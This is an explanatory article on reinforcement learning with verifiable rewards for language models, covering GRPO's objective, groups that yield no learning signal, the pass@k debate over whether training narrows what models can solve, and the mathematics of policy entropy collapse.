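# Exploration and entropy monitoring in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for language models

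## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and where does exploration enter it?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. In reinforcement learning, this probability distribution is called the policy. Training makes the token sequences that led to correct answers more probable and those that led to wrong answers less probable. The training set needs only problems and a way to check the results, so nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy.

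The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of a family of open models. Rewards had usually come from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. The Tulu developers replaced it with a simple checking function. For school mathematics, the function extracts the final number from the model's text and compares it with the known answer. For prompts such as "write at least three paragraphs", it tests whether the text meets the constraint. About 30,000 prompts were enough for this training. Adding a reward model's scores to the checking function's score made the results noisier. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular.

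In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions whose outcome is still uncertain instead of repeating those already known to earn reward. It matters in RLVR because the model learns only from text it generated itself. As Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, the model may never generate a good solution that it considers very improbable, and training then cannot reinforce that solution.

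### The training loop

In each training step, the model being trained, called the policy, generates a group of complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts. It samples each token from its own probabilities, so the rollouts differ. A program called the verifier then checks each rollout's final answer, or runs its code against tests, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The trainer compares the rewards within the group, adjusts the model's weights, and repeats the process on new problems with the updated model.

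The comparison is the step where algorithms differ most. The best-known method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the group's average reward as the expectation. The advantage of rollout i is

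Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token of the rollout receives the same advantage, whether it belonged to the decisive idea or to a routine line of algebra. DeepSeekMath drew 64 rollouts per question and still scored them with a learned reward model; RLVR keeps the arithmetic and puts the verifier in that model's place. *DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drew 16. Its verifier gives +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which makes no difference to the advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale.

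If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 rollouts is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If exactly one rollout succeeds, the average reward is 1/16 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is √15/16, or about 0.242. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, about 3.9, and each of the 15 failures gets −0.0625/0.242, about −0.26. If eight rollouts had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, so each successful rollout has much more weight when successes are rare.

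That weight alone doesn't determine how far a group moves the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the first update from a group equals the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by the contrast between its successes and failures. The contrast is the average direction in parameter space that makes the successes more probable, minus the same average for the failures. The standard deviation is 0.24 for one success in 16 and 0.5 for an even split, so if the contrast is equal, the group with one success moves the model about half as far.

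### The GRPO objective

From the advantages, GRPO builds a quantity that the trainer then increases by small changes to the weights θ:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min( rᵢₜ·Aᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) } ]

E is the average over problems and the groups of rollouts sampled for them. G is the number of rollouts in a group, oᵢ is the i-th rollout, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, and t indexes its tokens. The two sums average the expression in braces over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group.

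The importance ratio rᵢₜ is the probability that the current policy π_θ gives to a token, divided by the probability that the policy gave that token when generating the rollout. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1. Because generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, trainers often make several updates from one batch. The DAPO system makes 16. Each update moves the model a little further from the one that produced the data, and the ratio measures this change for each token.

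The clip function replaces any ratio below 1−ε with 1−ε and any ratio above 1+ε with 1+ε, where ε is usually 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy sampled it. If its rollout succeeded, raising the probability increases the objective only up to 0.36. If the rollout failed, lowering it increases the objective only down to 0.24. Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but updates driven by other tokens can still push a ratio past the limit. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms makes the rule one-sided. When a token from a successful rollout has become less probable, with a ratio of 0.5 for example, the minimum is the unclipped term, so training can still raise the token's probability.

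The clipping rule comes from PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average, while the same objective without any clipping or penalty scored −0.39, worse than acting at random. The tests used small networks, so the results are weak evidence about language models, but GRPO adopted the rule unchanged. The rule's two limits also affect exploration, and several later methods change them.

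The last term penalizes the current policy for drifting from a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy from earlier in training. KL divergence measures the drift, and β sets the weight of the penalty (0.04 in DeepSeekMath). DAPO omits the term on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

Data are on-policy when the policy being trained generated them, and off-policy when another policy did, such as a much older version, a stronger model, or a copy with altered weights. Yang and colleagues count PPO and GRPO as on-policy because their ratio corrects only for the small shift that builds up within one batch. In principle the same correction works for any off-policy data, but when the two policies differ a lot, the ratios vary widely and training becomes unstable. Mildly off-policy data are common in practice. For example, the Tulu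 developers had some processors generate text while others updated the weights, and always trained on the second most recent batch to keep the lag constant.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all 16 rollouts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Such a zero-advantage group contributes nothing to the update, apart from any KL penalty. For a success rate p and G rollouts, the probability of a zero-advantage group is p^G + (1−p)^G. With 16 rollouts and a success rate of 1%, the trainer has to visit a problem about seven times, on average, to get a first success. At 0.1%, it takes about 63 visits.

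Real training sets hold many such problems. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems whose creators had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 tries. With groups of 8, 44% of the groups would carry no signal, compared with 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. About 11% of the problems had either no success or no failure in the 64 recorded tries, and Bay and Yearick treat these as problems that larger groups would not help with. That is somewhat too pessimistic for the unsolved ones, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% has about an even chance of showing no success in 64 tries. For problems of medium difficulty, with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, *DRIFT* (2026) puts the share of useful groups at 83% or more, which corresponds to groups of 8.

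The trainer loses little by skipping an empty group when all 16 attempts succeeded, because the model has usually mastered the problem. An all-failed group is a greater loss, because the model has found nothing to learn from on a problem where it has most to learn. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats the all-failed group as the central case for this reason. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of such problems the "dead zone", and in its experiments ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems within 16 attempts.

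DAPO handles empty groups with dynamic sampling, which keeps generating responses until the batch contains only groups with both successes and failures. This keeps updates from shrinking as more problems become easy, but it doesn't help with a problem in the dead zone, which DAPO discards until the next visit. Such a problem can still leave the dead zone without first producing a success, because all problems share the same weights and training on others can raise the model's chance of solving it. Training on others can also lower that chance.

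### Pass@1 and pass@256

Whether training has widened or narrowed what a model can do is a question that a single accuracy figure cannot settle, and researchers mostly turn to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in general use. For each problem, generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

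pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. C(n−c, k) counts the choices that contain only wrong attempts, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include no correct one. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

Chen and colleagues showed that estimating the success rate as c/n and computing pass@k as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives a biased result. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, generate 300 attempts per problem and report pass@k up to k = 256. If one attempt in 300 is correct, a random selection of 256 contains it with probability 256/300, or 85%, while the biased formula gives 57%. The proper estimator is still sensitive to luck, since one correct attempt raises a problem's pass@256 from 0 to 85%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for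 relying on it: the attempts must be independent draws, and n must be reasonably large relative to k. With n = 300 and k = 256, the second condition is barely met, and the result is stable only when averaged over many problems.

Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single try, while pass@256 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 tries. The two measures can rank models differently. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. A model that solves each problem 2% of the time scores 2% on pass@1 but above 99% on pass@256. Bai and colleagues therefore interpret pass@1 as sampling efficiency and pass@256 as the boundary of the model's capability. Pass@256 can overstate capability, though, because a model can also guess a short numerical answer in 256 tries.

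How much a user gains from a high pass@k depends on whether there is a way to identify the correct attempt. Codex-S, a code-writing model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 37.7% of their problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used unit tests to choose the best attempt, and 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability.

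### Exploration in training and variety at test time

The literature uses "exploration" for two things, which *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) distinguishes. Historical exploration is the range of answers the model tries over the course of training. According to the paper, it improves pass@1 but doesn't guarantee that the final model's answers will be varied. Batch exploration is variety among the attempts the model produces together, and it is meant to keep answers varied at test time, when a user or evaluator samples the finished model many times. The paper finds that it improves pass@k but doesn't necessarily widen the range of answers tried during training.

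Exploration during training and variety in a model's outputs can easily occur without each other. A model might try forty different answers to a problem over several weeks, find the one that works, and finish by giving that answer in the same way every time. Another might produce the same dozen approaches throughout training, so that its outputs look varied in any single batch even though it never tries anything new. A method that raises pass@256 has therefore not necessarily helped the model discover anything during training, and neither has one that raises policy entropy, the usual measure of randomness in training logs.

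Methods for encouraging exploration fall into two families. Action-space methods change how the model samples tokens or how the trainer rewards them, for example by raising the temperature, which makes the next-token probabilities more even. Parameter-space methods add random noise to the model's weights and keep that noise fixed throughout each rollout.

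## Does this training narrow the range of problems a model can solve?

RLVR usually raises pass@1, often by a large margin. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before, even with many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that the base model (the model before RLVR) solves more problems than the trained one when both get enough attempts. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, but gives it no new ones. They call the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts its "reasoning boundary".

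### The base model overtakes the trained one

The mathematics experiments compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with versions that another group had trained with GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024, 30 problems from a US competition for strong high-school students. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most of the easier sets and 1,024 on AIME. The trained models led with one attempt, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, and the base models passed them at tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the largest base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Code generation and problems with images showed the same pattern.

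Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested it at intervals on 821 others and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
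| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell mostly after that. At step 150, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. So were the models trained with the five other algorithms, and three of the six also matched or beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test. These runs are stronger evidence for narrowing from long training on a small problem set than for narrowing from the start of RLVR.

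The researchers also compared which problems each model solved, because a trained model with a lower total could still solve some problems that the base model couldn't. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a published range of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, gaining one problem and losing four.

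A further test checked whether the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model. It used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. For two AIME problems, the test sampled 16 responses from each model and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so the trained model's responses were at least as predictable to the base model as its own typical output.

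Two randomly chosen problems are a small sample, and perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can obscure a single decisive step. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives one decisive token a probability of one in a million. That token adds 13.8/1,000 to the average negative log-probability and raises the perplexity by about 1.4%. The test therefore shows that the trained model's text is, on average, likely under the base model, but it doesn't rule out that a solution contains a step the base model would rarely take.

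A different kind of evidence supports the claim for easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model solved after RL but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most probable token. With random sampling, the base model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training in the study came from better formatting, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

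### What a high pass@k can establish

The most obvious weakness of the comparison is that a model can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right at least once in 256 tries with probability 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or 23%, and in 1,024 tries with probability 64%. *Beyond Pass@k* argues on these grounds that large k confounds ability with chance. Lucky guesses probably favour the base model, because a model whose wrong answers vary more has more chances to hit the right one.

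To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them on the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after problems with easily guessed answers were removed, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The code results are stronger evidence, because the two models' pass@k curves also cross on code, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

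Small benchmarks weaken some of this evidence. On a 30-problem AIME test, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *What Broke & Why* (2026) bases its conclusion that RLVR "does not expand" ability on a run in which Qwen3-14B gained 2.1 points at pass@1 while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 solved problems to 19. In the AIME comparison by Yue and colleagues, the models differed on four problems, all of which only the base model solved. If chance had decided each problem, this would happen one time in 16. Their case depends on the pattern repeating across many models and larger benchmarks.

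Finite sampling also creates apparent gains and losses. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 72% chance of solving it at least once in a second batch of 256. Two batches from the same model will therefore give different results on some problems, with about as many apparent gains as losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. Without a second batch from the base model, we can't tell how much of either figure is real change. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which base-solved problems a model loses. This is most useful when a second batch from the base model is included as a control.

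The grading program also affects which problems a model appears able to solve. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ways common verifiers reject correct answers, such as reading only the first boxed result or requiring the word "Answer:". These rules reject more correct answers from a base model that hasn't learned the expected format, so part of what looks like new ability after training may be better formatting.

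The main difficulty is telling whether a model cannot produce a solution or is only unlikely to. A language model gives every token some probability, so in principle it can produce any solution. However, Yue and colleagues sampled with top-p set to 0.95, a common setting that keeps only the most probable tokens at each position, up to a total probability of 95%. Some solutions that the model could otherwise produce therefore can't appear, however many attempts it makes.

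Even without that cut, 256 failures on a problem show only that the model's success rate is low. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* calculates that they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 1.2%. At a rate near 1%, ordinary training still finds an occasional success. The reasoning boundary therefore depends on the number of attempts, and training can find and reinforce solutions beyond it. If training raised a success rate from one in a million to one in ten, a user would call that a new ability. A strict reader of Yue and colleagues could reply that the base model already had the solution, and no practical number of samples could settle the disagreement.

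### Longer training

One reply is that most experiments stop too early and train on too little variety. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on roughly 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It used eight successive runs, periodically resetting the reference model and changing the data, group size and length limit when progress stalled. Average scores rose from the starting model's by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

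These are average scores for single attempts, so they can't refute a claim about large k. The largest gain also came partly from better formatting. The starting model often put its puzzle answers in the wrong kind of tags, even on simple tasks, and training corrected this.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran the missing test for mathematics. They collected high-school competition problems that open models of up to 8 billion parameters tended to fail in 1,024 attempts, and checked the answers with stronger models. NVIDIA's starting model had failed 115 of these problems. The first released version of its trained model solved 9 of the 115 within 1,024 attempts, and a second version with more training solved 11. Skywork-OR1-7B, whose developers used a higher temperature and adaptive control of entropy, solved 21 of the 99 that its own starting model had failed.

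Some of these successes could come from resampling, as with any set of problems chosen because a model failed them. Distilled models, which had learned from a stronger model's written solutions, did far better. Qwen3-4B solved 66 of 112 problems and Qwen3-8B solved 77 of 116. The training set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but small models can evidently learn to solve such problems, and RLVR mostly failed to find the solutions. The test includes only problems that the starting model failed, so it can't show whether prolonged training also made the model fail problems it used to solve.

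The model's starting point may affect the result as much as the length of training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on written solutions to the same questions, RL improved pass@1 but gave little or no benefit at larger k. The proposed explanation is that a model already trained on the solutions has less left to discover. The type of task can also change the result. In *INFUSER* (2026), which tests a self-training method, the trained model outperformed the base model up to k = 128 on four mathematics benchmarks, but on a general reasoning benchmark the two models' pass@k curves crossed at k = 4.

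### Gains hidden by losses

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that pass@256 falls but dispute what that implies. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at practically 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. Most updates in ordinary RLVR go to such problems. Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate, because the model can get lucky on a problem with a much lower true success rate, but the argument holds for most problems solved at least once.

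Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, mostly early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. A drop in pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new.

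In a second experiment, they updated the model only on groups in which all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO gives such groups zero advantage, so they assigned the failures a negative reward directly, which made the sampled wrong answers less probable. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on both benchmarks, although the model never received a correct solution to imitate. Their final method, which gives most weight to these groups, matched or beat the base model at pass@256 on four benchmarks. The margin was at most 0.4 points on three of them and three problems out of 30 on the fourth, AIME 2025. These results are good evidence that training doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but only weak evidence that it can widen that range.

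### Help from a teacher

Boundary-aware curriculum training reports much larger gains, but it relies on a teacher model. In each of its three rounds, the model first attempts every training problem 256 times, to identify those it rarely or never solves. The teacher then writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on these solutions. Ordinary GRPO follows, on problems in a difficulty range chosen from the results of those first attempts. The few worked examples are meant to raise the success rate on hard problems just enough for GRPO's groups of sampled answers to contain some successes.

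*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* applied this to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, and average pass@1 rose for every model. Ordinary RLVR changed pass@256 by −0.5 points on average, but individual results ranged from −18.2 to +24.4 points, so even without a teacher, whether pass@256 rises or falls depends on the model and the benchmark.

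Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed a problem 256 times, the curriculum-trained models solved 226. They failed 350 cases in total, so 38 of their failures were on problems the base models had solved. Resampling alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so it can't explain this imbalance.

There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. For one model, the benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86. The base models also score oddly low. Qwen2.5-7B gets 17.7% on MATH500 at pass@1, about half of what Yue and colleagues measured, so some of the gain could come from formatting. The main problem is the lack of a comparison with a model that received the teacher's solutions without RL. Yue and colleagues found that distillation raises the whole pass@k curve, so a gain that begins with a teacher doesn't contradict them.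 The results show that RLVR can build on a small amount of outside guidance, but not whether a model could have found those solutions by its own exploration.

### Mazes

Mazes avoid several of these problems because a program can check every move and different routes are easy to tell apart. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B on 30,000 correct maze solutions, then trained them with RLVR on 12,000 mazes. The models write each move as one of four tokens: left, right, up or down. The paper compares each fine-tuned model with the same model after RLVR.

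After RLVR, the models' visits were spread over fewer parts of the maze. For Qwen3-8B, the entropy of the visits, measured over 1,000 attempts per maze, fell from 2.34 to 1.81, where a higher value means the visits are spread more evenly. Part of this drop is improvement, since a model that stops walking into walls has fewer ways to go wrong. The trained models were more certain in corridors, where the right move is unambiguous.

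To separate that improvement from a loss of variety among valid moves, Saha and colleagues blocked certain moves while Qwen3-8B solved 500 mazes:

| Condition | Solved before RLVR | Solved after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| No moves blocked | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| Shortest path blocked at one point | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Blocking moves into walls helped the fine-tuned model far more than the RLVR model, as expected if RLVR had already taught its model to avoid them. But the fine-tuned model then solved many more mazes than the RLVR model, which suggests that RLVR had made valid alternatives less likely too. Some of the fine-tuned model's 62.6% may come from wandering, since random legal moves can reach the exit of a small maze if the model is allowed enough of them. In the last row, the RLVR model lost a larger share of its successes when it had to leave the shortest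 path, but with so few solved mazes the difference is within the margin of error.

Less variety did not make the models worse at correcting mistakes. When placed in a dead end, Qwen3-8B assigned the move back out an average probability of 0.7% before RLVR and 15.4% after. For SmolLM3-3B, the probability rose from 6.5% to 16.9%. In mathematics, Saha and colleagues inserted an irrelevant step into a partial solution. RLVR models recovered to reach the right answer more often than distilled ones, by 4 to 7 percentage points for three models and 29 for a fourth.

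## What is policy entropy, and why does it fall during training?

Training logs usually track a loss of variety as "policy entropy". Entropy measures how uncertain a random choice is. It is zero when one outcome is certand and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. In RLVR without countermeasures, policy entropy tends to drop quickly to a very low level, a pattern known as entropy collapse. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall came in the first 200 steps and 94% in the first 800.

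### Token entropy and the entropy of whole rollouts

If p(v) is the probability that the model gives token v at some position in a text, the entropy at that position is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. They contribute 0.095, 0.217 and 0.046, so the entropy is about 0.36 nats. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.10 nats.

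Token entropy is this quantity averaged over the positions of the sampled rollouts, and it is the value that training logs record. Cui and colleagues average within each rollout and then across rollouts, while Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, pool all tokens, so a rollout of 4,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 400.

The entropy of whole rollouts, or sequence entropy, is a different quantity, although Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, note that both often go by the name "policy entropy". It applies the same formula to complete texts:

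H(Y | x) = −Σ_y π(y | x) · log π(y | x)

Here x is the problem, and the sum runs over every response y the model could write. There are too many responses to list, but the sequence entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a rollout, so a sample of rollouts is enough to estimate it. The logged figure averages the token entropies along the rollout instead of summing them.

Dividing by length can hide the choices that matter most. If a model picks between two solution strategies with equal probability at its first token, then writes 999 more tokens deterministically, its sequence entropy is 0.69 nats but its token entropy is only 0.0007. A second model always uses the same strategy but picks between two synonyms with equal probability at every tenth token. Its token entropy is 0.069 nats, a hundred times higher. Length alone can also change the logged figure. If a model makes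 ten even choices between two options in a 500-token solution, the average is 0.014 nats. If it learns to add 500 tokens of routine checking, the average halves even though the ten choices are unchanged.

### Forking tokens

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a token entropy of about 0.37 nats on its training problems before training. This is almost the same as in the three-token example, but it is an average, so the model's uncertainty may be concentrated at a few positions. For example, the average would be about the same if one position in five had an entropy of 1.8 nats and the rest had none.

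Real models are closer to the second picture. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified a small minority of high-entropy "forking" tokens, where the reasoning can continue in different directions. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of the work, these tokens account for most of the gains from policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. Wang and colleagues therefore trained models on the high-entropy tokens alone and reported better performance.

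Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using only the 20%, 30% or 40% of tokens with the highest entropy. They reported the best of the three settings, which averaged 44.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2% for ordinary GRPO. Nearly all of the difference came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where the score rose from 28.0% to 31.9%, and which they also used to choose which checkpoint of each run to test. The result is weak evidence that training on forking tokens alone works better, but good evidence that a trainer can ignore at least 60% of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

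Most tokens matter little because the update barely changes the scores of tokens that are already very likely. The model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. When the model samples a token with probability p, a plain gradient step changes that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. The logit of a token with probability 0.999 therefore changes 1/500 as much as that of a token with probability 0.5.

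### The covariance account

The conversion from logits z to probabilities is the softmax function:

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Raising one token's logit increases that token's probability and shrinks all the others by the same factor. In the three-token example, if the first token rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the other two halve to 0.045 and 0.005, and the entropy falls from 0.36 to 0.21 nats. If the second token rises from 0.09 to 0.15 instead, the first falls to 0.84, and the entropy rises to 0.47 nats. Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on how likely the token it promotes already was.

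Calculus makes this exact for small changes. The derivative of the entropy with respect to one logit is

∂H/∂z_a = −p(a) · (log p(a) + H)

The average of log p under the model's own distribution is −H, by the definition of entropy. The bracket therefore measures how far a token's log-probability lies above or below average. Multiplying each derivative by the change in its logit, Δz_a, and adding up gives

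ΔH ≈ −Σ_a p(a) · (log p(a) + H) · Δz_a = −Cov(log p, Δz)

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely tokens. Cui and colleagues adapted this result from an earlier derivation by Liu (2025).

Nothing so far depends on reinforcement learning. To bring it in, the derivation needs to connect logit changes to rewards. Under a plain policy gradient with learning rate η, the expected change in a token's logit is η · p(a) · A(a), where A(a) is the advantage of choosing token a. Substituting this gives

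ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, p · A)

For the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for the shape of the probability distribution, the factor p drops out and the result is −η · Cov(log p, A).

Entropy therefore falls whenever the tokens a model already favours also tend to earn higher rewards. This is normal for a competent model, which is more often right when it is confident. Cui and colleagues found higher covariance on easier problems and lower covariance on harder ones, where the model's preferences predict success less well. They also found that a few tokens have much higher covariance than the rest. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance term averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Their methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrict updates on these high-covariance tokens.

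The derivation assumes that every token in every context has its own logit, which training can adjust independently. In a real network, all contexts share the same weights, so an update for one token also shifts logits in other contexts. To test the result in practice, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with fully on-policy GRPO and compared the covariance with the drop in entropy at each step. Both were large early in training and then levelled off at lower values, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. However, the test treated each whole response as a single action, so it compared only overall trends and didn't check the formula for individual tokens.

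### Four cases

Hao and colleagues worked out the entropy change from a single sampled token. In their approximation, a token with probability p contributes

ΔH ≈ −(η/L) · m · r · A · p(1 − p) · (log p + H)

L is the number of tokens in the group of rollouts, and r is the GRPO importance ratio, which is 1 at the first update. The factor m is 0 if clipping removes the token from the update and 1 otherwise. The factor 1 − p comes from the size of the logit change, which the formula multiplies by the derivative above.

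All factors except A and the last bracket are zero or positive, so the signs of those two determine whether entropy rises or falls. The bracket changes sign where log p = −H, or p = e^(−H). *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same threshold. In the three-token example, the threshold is e^(−0.36), or about 0.70. At a forking position with an entropy of 2 nats, it is about 0.14, so a token with a probability of 0.3 counts as likely there.

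For the 0.9 token, p(1 − p) is 0.09 and the bracket is −0.105 + 0.358 = 0.252. Rewarding it with an advantage of 1 changes the entropy by −0.09 × 0.252 = −0.023, in units of η/L. For the 0.09 token, p(1 − p) is 0.082 and the bracket is −2.408 + 0.358 = −2.050, so the same reward changes the entropy by +0.168. A negative advantage reverses both signs, which gives four cases:

| Sampled token | Advantage | Name in Hao and colleagues | Entropy change in the example |
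|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (0.9) | +1 | Exploitation | −0.023 |
| Unlikely (0.09) | +1 | Exploration | +0.168 |
| Unlikely (0.09) | −1 | Suppression | −0.168 |
| Likely (0.9) | −1 | Error correction | +0.023 |

Training on wrong answers can therefore lower entropy as well as raise it. It lowers entropy when it makes an already unlikely choice even rarer, and raises it when it shifts probability from a confident choice to the alternatives.

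The proof leaves out the part of the update that moves the logits of all the other tokens in the opposite direction to the sampled token's. Including those shifts changes the results for a positive advantage to −0.040 for the 0.9 token and +0.37 for the 0.09 token. The signs stay the same here, but they could flip for a token close to the threshold. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a version with an additional term that depends on the position but not on the sampled token.

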